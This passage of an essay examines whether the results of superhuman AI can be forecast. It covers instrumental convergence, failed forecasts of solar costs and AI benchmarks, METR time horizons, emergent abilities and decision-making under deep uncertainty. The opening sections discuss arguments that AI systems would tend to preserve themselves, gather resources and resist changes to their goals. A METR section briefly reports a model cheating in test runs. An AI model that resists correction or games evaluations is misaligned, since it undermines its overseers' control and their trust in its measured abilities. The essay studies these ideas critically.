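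A long list of possible goals would matter less if most of them led to similar behaviour along the way. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, because each of these is useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it *instrumental convergence*. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds the condition that the agent must choose actions because it expects them to bring about some result, and must be able to find the useful strategy.

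In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea by using decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. A small case illustrates one of his results. A machine can go through a left-hand door to one outcome, or through a right-hand door to a room where it can choose among three others. If how much it likes each of the four outcomes is drawn independently from the same distribution, its favourite is behind the right-hand door three times out of four. So we can predict its first move fairly well without knowing what it wants.

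Gallow found that agents with random desires tend to favour actions that keep more choices open, leave less to chance and preserve their present desires. He found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe. A defender might answer that a machine has no choices left once it is switched off, and that money usually brings more choices. This is plausible in many situations, but the forecast then depends on facts about the situation as well as on what it means to be rational.

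The example with the doors also depends on how the forecaster counts outcomes, which is the weakness that misled d'Alembert. If the forecaster divides the left-hand outcome into five slightly different ones, the machine's favourite will usually be on the left. Developers also train machines towards particular behaviour rather than choosing their goals at random, so evidence about the training should count for more than an average over all possible goals.

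### Goldfish and general understanding

Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish suggests that even these general forecasts are too ambitious, because a goldfish can't form any theory about human goals. Hanson replied in 1998 that the comparison assumes no creature can understand one far more intelligent than itself. He thought understanding depends mainly on whether a mind can handle abstract ideas and on how much it knows about minds. Goldfish can't think abstractly, but people can, and they already have sciences of computation, language and the brain that apply to minds unlike their own. If the best account of some future mind needed a new concept, Hanson saw little reason to think we couldn't develop it or have it explained to us.

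He added that individuals may have limits, but groups of people already manage things that no member understands. In the mailing-list discussion that followed, Damien Sullivan gave the example of the Boeing 747, saying he had heard that no single person fully understands it. A traveller who books a flight on one is dealing with an organisation whose abilities far exceed her own, yet she predicts quite successfully that it will take her to her destination.

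The airline, however, consists of people and has purposes that she knows, so it is weaker evidence about minds whose purposes are unfamiliar. Hanson's reply also helps more with understanding than with forecasting, because an explanation that the greater mind gives after the event is too late for anyone who needed to prepare for it. An explanation may also be too long for anyone to finish, as Deep Blue's calculations would be on paper.

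Vinge took Hanson's point to be that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, "though perhaps slowly". He gave reasons for his contrary intuition, but apologised because several of them relied on assumptions about superhuman minds, in particular that they would resemble computer systems spread over many machines. So he had to assume something about how such minds would work even to argue that we couldn't understand them.

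Replying to Nielsen in the same set of comments, Vinge recalled suggesting that, after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear exceptions in physics and mathematics. The rest of the suggestion is a forecast about ability and doesn't indicate which goals the greater minds would choose.

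## How forecasts of fast technical change have failed

Nobody can yet check a forecast about a superhuman mind, but people have been forecasting fast technical change for decades, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. When one fails, the forecaster's model may have been wrong, the measure may have been a poor guide to what the forecaster cared about, or every method anyone tried may have failed. Only the last of these is evidence for claim B, that no possible forecaster could succeed, and it is weak evidence unless people tried many dissimilar methods.

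### Solar power and the floor under its price

Governments planning for climate change rely on integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate in one set of equations. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections that nine teams had made with such models. In these projections, the cost of solar power systems fell by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and in none did it fall by as much as 6% a year. The actual fall over that period was 15% a year.

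The gap between the projected and actual rates compounds over time. After ten years, the average projected fall of 2.6% a year would leave the cost at 77% of its starting value, and the fastest projected fall, 6% a year, would leave it at 54%. The actual fall of 15% a year leaves it at 20%. The average projection for 2020 was therefore nearly four times too high, and the lowest was more than two and a half times too high. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also projected costs for solar electricity well above what happened, even in its scenarios with the fastest technical progress.

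The modellers can reply that these were projections and not forecasts. That is true, but it moves the question to the assumptions behind them. Many of the models contained a rule that works well for solar power, called *Wright's law*. If x is the total amount of a product that people have ever made, the law gives its unit cost as

cost = c · x^(−w),

where c and w are constants for that product. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Suppose each doubling cuts the cost of solar power by 20%. The energy from solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years, which means a doubling about every 1.9 years. The cost should then fall by about 11% a year, close to the long-run average of roughly 10%.

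In the energy models, cheaper solar power leads people to build more of it, which makes it cheaper still. Without some limit, a model can show solar replacing the world's power stations faster than anyone thinks possible. So the modellers added limits by hand, including a *floor cost* below which the price could never fall. Real costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for them.

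A 2010 forecast without the limits used Wright's law to predict the cost of solar power in 2020. It was far more accurate than any projection the IEA or the integrated assessment teams made at the time. Forecasters could therefore have avoided most of the error in the official figures by using data they already had.

Experts may have had a social reason to assume a price floor. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in price in ten years, even though the price of solar power had already fallen that fast. He also warned that prices might still hit a floor. They had risen slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, the material in most panels, had become expensive.

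### Testing a trend on the past

One good forecast from 2010 could have been lucky. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested an even simpler rule on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. The rule generalises Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. It assumes that a technology's cost will keep changing at its average yearly percentage rate over the last few years. For each past year, Farmer and Lafond used only the latest six years of costs available at the time to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all.

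They also worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. Write y for the logarithm of the cost, μ for its average yearly change, and n for a random shock, so that

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n.

Suppose the shocks have a variance of K², and the forecaster estimates μ from m past changes. If she forecasts τ years ahead, the average squared error in y is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The shocks contribute τ, because a new one arrives each year and none fades. Her mistake about μ contributes τ²/m, because she repeats it in every year of the forecast. A longer history would reduce τ²/m, which is learnable error, but not τ, which is irreducible for anyone who has only the past costs.

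The actual errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by assuming that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way. They chose the strength of this tendency afterwards to match the errors, although they fitted this one number to more than 6,000 forecasts.

They had 33 past price changes for solar panels, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and their formula gives a median price of 15 cents in 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18. It also gives about a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The range is very wide, but an investor could use it, and she would know how often such ranges had been right before.

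These tests leave out part of the forecaster's problem. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on past data for solar power, they gave it the amount that people later built. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to predict that amount too. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found signs that progress was slightly slower than their rule predicted.

More recent solar forecasts have had mixed results. The trade publication pv magazine describes a comparison of 150 scenarios from 40 studies for the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries. A few studies tracked the fall in the price of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the steep drop that came later, when polysilicon became cheap again. Of the changes in solar prices, this drop comes closest to being unpredictable by any method, though the firms that made polysilicon presumably knew how much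 new capacity they were building.

The same article reports that the research firm BloombergNEF's forecasts of solar installations, made in the first quarter of each year, have averaged about 10% below the actual figure since 2011. Anyone who noticed the pattern could have removed most of that average error by raising each forecast by about 11%.

### Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence

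In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant subject or *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting political events. The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about artificial intelligence.

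| What AI systems did better than expected | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models raised all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives the whole set a 1 in 32,000 chance, but that calculation wrongly assumes the outcomes were independent.

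The same people expected too much from green technology, so a general habit of expecting too little from technology doesn't explain the surprise. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year, the superforecasters' forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

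Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute points out that the rules had an advantage, since many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

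Later panels have made similar mistakes about artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked experts in late 2025 how well the best system would do on a set of hard programming problems. Their median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier systems had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so a little luck could make a forecast look very bad.

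The Institute's 2026 panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete 50% of the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median and was close to the other two, with more than seven months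 of the year left.

The experts' answers imply that they expected progress to slow sharply. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026. But the median expert gave even odds that it would reach 8 hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours by the end of that year would require a doubling only about every three years after 2026. The two medians may come from different people, and progress may still slow, but the panel needed a reason to expect a slowdown soon after a run of faster progress.

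### Trends that people published in advance

A curve drawn through the data afterwards proves nothing about predictability, so a fair test uses forecasts that people published beforehand.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that AI models' 50% time horizon, the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It also found that growth might have sped up since 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at a doubling every four months. If growth did speed up, forecasts that extended the seven-month trend would have been too low.

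Over the following twelve months, 110 minutes would grow to about 6 hours with a doubling time of seven months and to nearly 15 hours with one of four months. In May 2026 METR put the Mythos preview at 16 hours or more. The faster trend came close, but the slower one was too low by a factor of at least 2.7. Both trends were in print by July 2025, and a forecaster would have had to choose between them. The seven-month trend was a sensible choice because it rested on six years of data, but it would have produced a poor forecast.

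Several other people published numerical forecasts early enough to be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the trend extrapolation he had published in March 2025 and found that it had underestimated progress by the end of 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had expected even slower progress. The heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

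*AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace it had described. They later raised this to about 75% on preliminary data. At those rates, something the scenario placed a year away would take 16 to 18 months. The first estimate depended on grouping the predictions by type. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

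AI progress over the last few years was faster than the superforecasters expected and slower than *AI 2027* predicted. This makes it hard to argue that the progress was impossible to forecast. Forecasts can still get dates badly wrong, since a small mistake in a rate can cause a large error in a date.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine with human-level general intelligence, and how quickly developers were gaining access to that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her assumptions have held up well, including that progress would come mainly from more computing power. Yet her estimated date, in the 2050s, now looks too late to most people who follow the subject.

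Suppose the machine required 10¹² times the computation developers could use in 2020. If the effective amount available grew tenfold every two and a half years, the machine would arrive in 2050. If it grew tenfold every 15 months, the machine would arrive in 2035. The two forecasts share every assumption except the growth rate. Cotra's date can't be judged wrong yet, because it looks too late only in comparison with newer forecasts, which may also be mistaken.

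### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Forecasters of artificial intelligence have also faced apparent jumps in ability. When developers train a language model with more computing power, its average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which they call a *scaling law*, but its success on particular tasks may not change so smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it just by extending the smaller models' results.

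An ability of a large language model is called emergent if it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. This definition refers to only one method of prediction, but many people took examples of emergent abilities to mean that new abilities arrive without warning. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps in ability often came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a smooth improvement can look like a sudden jump.

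Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and mistakes in different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p solves the problem with probability p¹⁰. At 90% per step it solves 35% of problems, and at 98% it solves 82%. Now suppose every tenfold increase in computing power halves the error rate on each step.

| Computing power | Correct steps | Correct answers |
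|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 78% |

A researcher who gives the smallest model 100 problems has about a 55% chance of seeing it fail them all, and may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether. A colleague who marks each step sees that the model gets 60% of the steps right. After two or three models, he can see the error halving and work out when whole answers will start to be correct. The future was equally predictable for both researchers, but only the colleague used a measure that showed the improvement.

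The jump can still matter. Someone who needs a working computer program has no use for one that is 60% correct, so for that person the system goes from useless to useful over a short range. The change is just as abrupt under a different score, but it is easier to predict if the forecaster knows which steps the task needs and how to score them.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that changing the metric sometimes removes apparent emergence, while other improvements remain, in another group's words, "stubbornly emergent". At best, performance on a task is roughly a straight-line function of some transformation of the model's error in predicting text, which makes it easy to extrapolate, but for some tasks no such relationship holds. The paper also cites 2025 work that found scaling laws hard to reproduce and sensitive to the training set-up, the choice of equation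 and the fitting method.

Newer methods do better on at least some tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast each language model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its errors on individual pieces of text, rather than only their average. The network's forecasts for 66 tasks were off by 1.99% on average, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on tasks and kinds of model that were absent from its training data.

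Part of that gain comes from a more flexible model, and part from inputs that other forecasters had averaged away. So some error that seemed irreducible came from discarding information, as when Dana ignored the bus drivers' rota. But a small average error can hide a few large ones, and extending an existing record of accuracy is easier than predicting an ability no model has yet shown.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still describes turning scaling laws into practical guidance for future models as an open challenge. It lists several attempted remedies. One is to predict a model's error on text from computing power, and then predict performance from that error. Another is to pick out groups of tasks that scale smoothly, which helps only with those tasks. The paper also cites evidence that performance looks more predictable when developers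 have trained their models further on the test or on similar tasks. In that case, a forecaster could predict test scores very well even though the test had become a poor guide to what the models can do elsewhere.

Forecasters therefore missed the early jumps mostly because their measures were flawed, and partly because their models were. Nobody has found a good way to forecast performance in tasks where it still jumps on every measure, but researchers have been looking for only a few years.

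### When the measure runs out

METR introduced its time horizon partly because new systems soon mastered earlier tests. The horizon is measured in hours of human work, which have no obvious upper limit, although any given set of tasks does. METR's original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR gets from tasks to a horizon. It runs a system about eight times on each task, and then fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the time that people need. Write t for that time, h for the 50% horizon and b for the steepness of the curve. The chance of success is then

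1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, since 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8.

When the horizon h is well inside the range of task lengths, METR has results for tasks both shorter and longer than h. The estimate becomes less reliable when a system completes most of the longest tasks. Suppose b is 1 and a system completes eight out of ten tasks that take a person 16 hours. If these results alone determined the curve, the system's horizon would be 64 hours. With nine successes, it would be 144 hours. A single extra success would more than double the estimate, even though nobody has tested the system on anything longer than 16 hours.

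METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as new systems appear, warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. A month later METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the system had cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

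METR's estimate is too uncertain to show which forecast was right, or whether the forecasters had a good model of progress. Extending the trends from o3 to June 2026 gives 7 hours for the seven-month trend and 21 hours for the four-month trend. The slower trend came a little closer if the true figure was 11.3 hours, but if it was 71 or 270, the faster trend was much closer and still too low.

Here the measure failed, but nothing about this episode suggests that AI systems had become harder to predict. A fire's temperature doesn't become unpredictable because a thermometer stops at 50 degrees. A reader who saw only the chart might have wrongly concluded that progress was halting if the estimates were bunched at the top of the range, or that it was chaotic if they were scattered between 11 and 270 hours.

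METR can repair the measure by adding longer tasks. When it re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems on a new set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the uncertainty of the old ones (METR, 2026). But timing three skilled people on each of 50 tasks lasting 100 hours would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of work for one person. If systems keep improving at the recent rate, their horizons will double many times before a small staff finishes that work.

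### Questions to ask about a failed forecast

These cases suggest some questions that can help to locate the fault.

1. *Did anyone publish a better forecast beforehand?* If so, somebody could predict the outcome, unless the forecast was a lucky one.
2. *What did the better forecaster have that the others lacked?* If she used the same data, the others had a bad model. If she had more data, their error may have been irreducible for them, but it wasn't for everyone.
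3. *Were the errors all on one side?* When 2,905 projections all miss in the same direction, there is something to learn from them. Errors that scatter evenly around the truth leave less to correct.
4. *Did the failed methods share an assumption?* *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's law and found that they usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If both fail on some technology, that is hardly more evidence of unpredictability than if one does.
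5. *Would another reasonable way of scoring reverse the verdict?* If it would, the measure needs fixing before anyone judges the forecasters.
6. *Was the forecast about a total or about one event?* Way and colleagues note that the cost of solar power is predictable even though the particular inventions that lower it are not.

None of the answers can establish claim B, but they can show how far other explanations for the failures have been ruled out. If many different methods have failed despite good data and a sound measure, with errors in both directions, it becomes reasonable to suspect that fast technical change is itself unpredictable.

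These cases may not be representative. Solar power is a famous failure of forecasting because a simple method did so much better than the official ones. Suppose official forecasters fail badly on 100 subjects, somebody finds a better method for 20 of them, and people mostly write about those 20. A reader would conclude that forecasts fail because of bad models, even though nobody knows whether the other 80 failed for that reason or because the subjects were unpredictable.

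The objection applies to some of the research too. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They based this decision on each technology's full record, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. Expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond report that their main results changed little when they varied which data they included, but their rule is still a rule for technologies that improve.

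Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. A forecast of no change would do quite well for most technologies, but a forecast of steadily falling costs would do much better for a few. It is hard to tell early on which kind a new technology is. The tournament's participants seem to have got this wrong for hydrogen, and official modellers made the opposite mistake for solar power.

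So we can't infer from the cases what share of failures comes from bad models. But they show that forecasts can be confident, widely shared and badly wrong even when a method that works exists.

A fairer sample would consist of questions chosen before the chooser knew which had a good forecasting method. The 2022 tournament comes close. On the first 38 questions to be resolved, extending the trend did at least as well as the human forecasters. But these questions had the shortest horizons, and a trend is less likely to break in two or three years than in ten. The next group comes due in 2030 and includes the cost of hydrogen again.

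## What to believe and do when no model can be trusted

A forecaster whose model fails has to go back to what she would have believed without it, and she usually has other evidence to use. When the doomsday equation stopped working, demographers still had birth and death rates. A government deciding this year whether to pay for hydrogen plants can't wait until 2030 to learn whose forecasts were right. Even if it distrusts every model its advisers offer, it knows what the plants cost now, how often new technologies have become much cheaper, and how much it could lose.

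### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster can also allow for a model's failure before it happens. Suppose the authors of a safety report put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the authors' argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and S for "the argument is sound". Then

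P(X) = P(X | S) · P(S) + P(X | not S) · P(not S),

where P(X | S) is the probability of X if S is true. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if it is, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101,

or about one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the authors refined their calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would hardly change. If somebody checked the argument and cut the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, the total would fall to about one in 90,000.

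Flaws in research and calculations are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal checked its papers as closely as the top journals do. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on the calculations.

A mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because no theory of his time included the heat from radioactivity. The designers of an American nuclear bomb tested in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one kind of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons when they expected at most eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation mistake in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

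Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States had a chance below two in a billion per year of causing one type of disaster. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they had calculated.

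The argument was flawed because it relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. They found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion held.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would cause a disaster. That figure can only be the probability of a disaster assuming the argument behind it is right, because nobody has a record of arguments that fail less than once in 10⁴⁰ times.

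Mangano's published work with Steven Giddings on the collider offers better reassurance than a tiny probability. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. Even if they did not evaporate, other physics suggested that the collider could not make dangerous ones. And if it could, natural collisions should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, but arguments that share a theory can fail together.

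The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not S), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Some readers worried that taking this chance into account would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. A collider is different because it produces conditions nobody has studied up close.

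The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone has an argument that superhuman machines are 99.9999% certain to kill everyone. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 20% chance of the disaster if it is, the total probability is 92%. If the argument is certainly wrong, the probability is P(X | not S), which is 20% here. Refuting the argument shows only that it gives no reason to raise that number, though people who refute such arguments sometimes treat the number as zero.

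### Putting a number on ignorance

Someone who knows very little still needs a value for P(X | not S). One old method is to give every possibility the same probability, but Grace's list of futures showed that the result depends on how she divides them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a neater example in 1989. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about it. How likely is the next cube to have a side of no more than half a foot?

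| What we treat as equally likely | The cubes in question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths of side up to 1 foot | Up to ½ foot | 1/2 |
| All areas of face up to 1 square foot | Up to ¼ square foot | 1/4 |
| All volumes up to 1 cubic foot | Up to ⅛ cubic foot | 1/8 |

Each row describes the same cubes, and we know nothing that favours one row over another. We could choose between them if we learned how the factory works, for instance that a worker sets the side length with a random dial, but then we would no longer be ignorant.

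Some economists concluded that people should not assign a probability in such cases. Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people know the odds or can measure them, from *uncertainty*, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper in 20 years' time: "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had worked out the odds.

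Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar view of artificial intelligence in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a sound probability estimate needs either many similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject policies that depend on multiplying such estimates by the size of the harm.

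Bayesians, who treat every probability as a degree of belief, reply to Keynes that any decision implies a judgment about the odds. Suppose a town can spend £1 million on a wall that would prevent a £200 million flood. The wall is worth building if the chance of that flood is above 0.5%. A council that refuses to estimate the chance must still either build the wall or not, so it acts as if the chance were above or below 0.5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough estimates of AI risk in this way. Rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, for example, had no large trials to draw on.

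The reply is right that the council has to choose, but the council doesn't necessarily need one exact number to do so. If its experts' estimates run from 1% to 10%, it should build the wall, whichever expert is right. If they run from 0.1% to 10%, the decision depends on which experts it believes, and an average would hide that. This is one reason to state a range. One contributor to the online discussion *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* suggests that the range should widen steadily as events become less like anything in the past.

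Ranges have their own problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2010. Suppose Julia's probability for rain tomorrow is a range from 10% to 80%. A friend offers her a bet that loses £10 if it rains and wins £15 if it doesn't. At 80% this is a bad bet, so she may refuse it. He then offers one that wins £15 if it rains and loses £10 if it doesn't. At 10% this is a bad bet, so she may refuse again. But if she had taken both, she would have gained £5 whatever the weather. Anyone with a single probability would have taken at least one, because the first is good below 60% and the second above 40%.

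Two equal probabilities can reflect different amounts of knowledge, and how far each would move with new evidence shows the difference. Suppose Julia assigns a 50% probability to heads for a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. She also assigns 50% to heads for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, because she treats every possible bias as equally likely. If each coin then lands heads eight times in ten tosses, her probability of heads rises to only 50.3% for the first coin but to 75% for the second, because she knew less about it.

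Both methods are defensible. With a range, a council can see at once whether its decision depends on the disagreement, while a single number makes it easier to keep a series of choices consistent. Neither method justifies leaving out the estimate.

### Safe, doomed or not worth planning for

The claim that nobody can predict what will follow superhuman intelligence supports neither reassurance nor a forecast of disaster, though people draw both conclusions from it. An engineer who can't work out whether a bridge will hold has no reason to call it safe, and likewise the lack of proof that anything will go wrong is no reason not to worry. Forecasting disaster contradicts the claim that nobody can make a forecast. Disaster may still follow, but the argument for it has to come from knowledge about how such machines work or what their developers are likely to get wrong.

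Ordinary unpredictability doesn't make planning pointless. A householder who has no idea whether her house will burn down can still sensibly buy a smoke alarm, because she knows it would help if there were a fire and do little harm if there weren't. Planning requires some idea of how our actions change the chances of good and bad outcomes, but it doesn't require knowing which outcome will happen.

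If a strong enough version of claim B is true, and no possible forecaster could succeed, we would lack even that idea. Bostrom worried in 1998 that if nobody can know how present actions would affect the later world, we have no reason to try to make the transition go well. We would also have no reason to hurry it, delay it or leave it alone. A person who says the future is unknowable and then recommends any of these for its long-run effects must think she knows something about the future.

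Claim B can be weaker than that. Perhaps no one can say what the world will be like in a century, but a forecaster may still know that a particular safeguard makes one kind of accident less likely.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think we lack even this knowledge about the total effects of what we do. In 2000 James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that we can foresee only a tiny part of our actions' effects, so we are clueless about which actions turn out best.

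*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) shows how even a small act can have unpredictable effects. Somebody stops to help an old woman across the road. Both of them then delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people conceive different children as a result, who lead different lives. These later effects probably don't cancel out. If 10,000 later effects each independently add or subtract one unit of good, with equal chances, their total will typically be about 100 units from zero. If helping the woman is worth one unit, the chance that it turns out better overall is only about 50.4%.

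Greaves denies that this should trouble the helper. For every story in which helping leads to a terrible child and walking past leads to a kind one, there is another in which the outcomes are swapped. The helper has no reason to think either story more likely, so the two cancel out and helping is still one unit better on average. Lenman objected that this relies on giving equal probabilities to possibilities we know nothing about, which causes problems in cases like the cube factory. Greaves's use of equal probabilities still seems sound, because each story here has an exact opposite, whereas in the factory nobody can say which possibilities to treat as equal.

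She thinks the problem is real when there are reasons on both sides that don't mirror each other. Suppose a donor is considering funding AI safety research. The research might prevent accidents, but it might also make AI more useful and so bring dangerous systems sooner. These effects have different causes, so the donor can't assume that they cancel. Say the research does 100 units of good in the first case and 100 units of harm in the second. If the donor's probability for the first case is a range from 40% to 60%, the expected result runs from 20 units of harm to 20 units of good.

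Under the *maximality rule*, the donor may choose any option unless another is better at every probability in her range, so she may pay for the research or not. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argued that this rule is plausible and that it conflicts with many priorities recommended by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. The donor could instead choose a single probability, as a Bayesian would, but then she should pay at 51% and not at 49%. If she can't say why she chose one number over the other, it gives her little reason to act either way.

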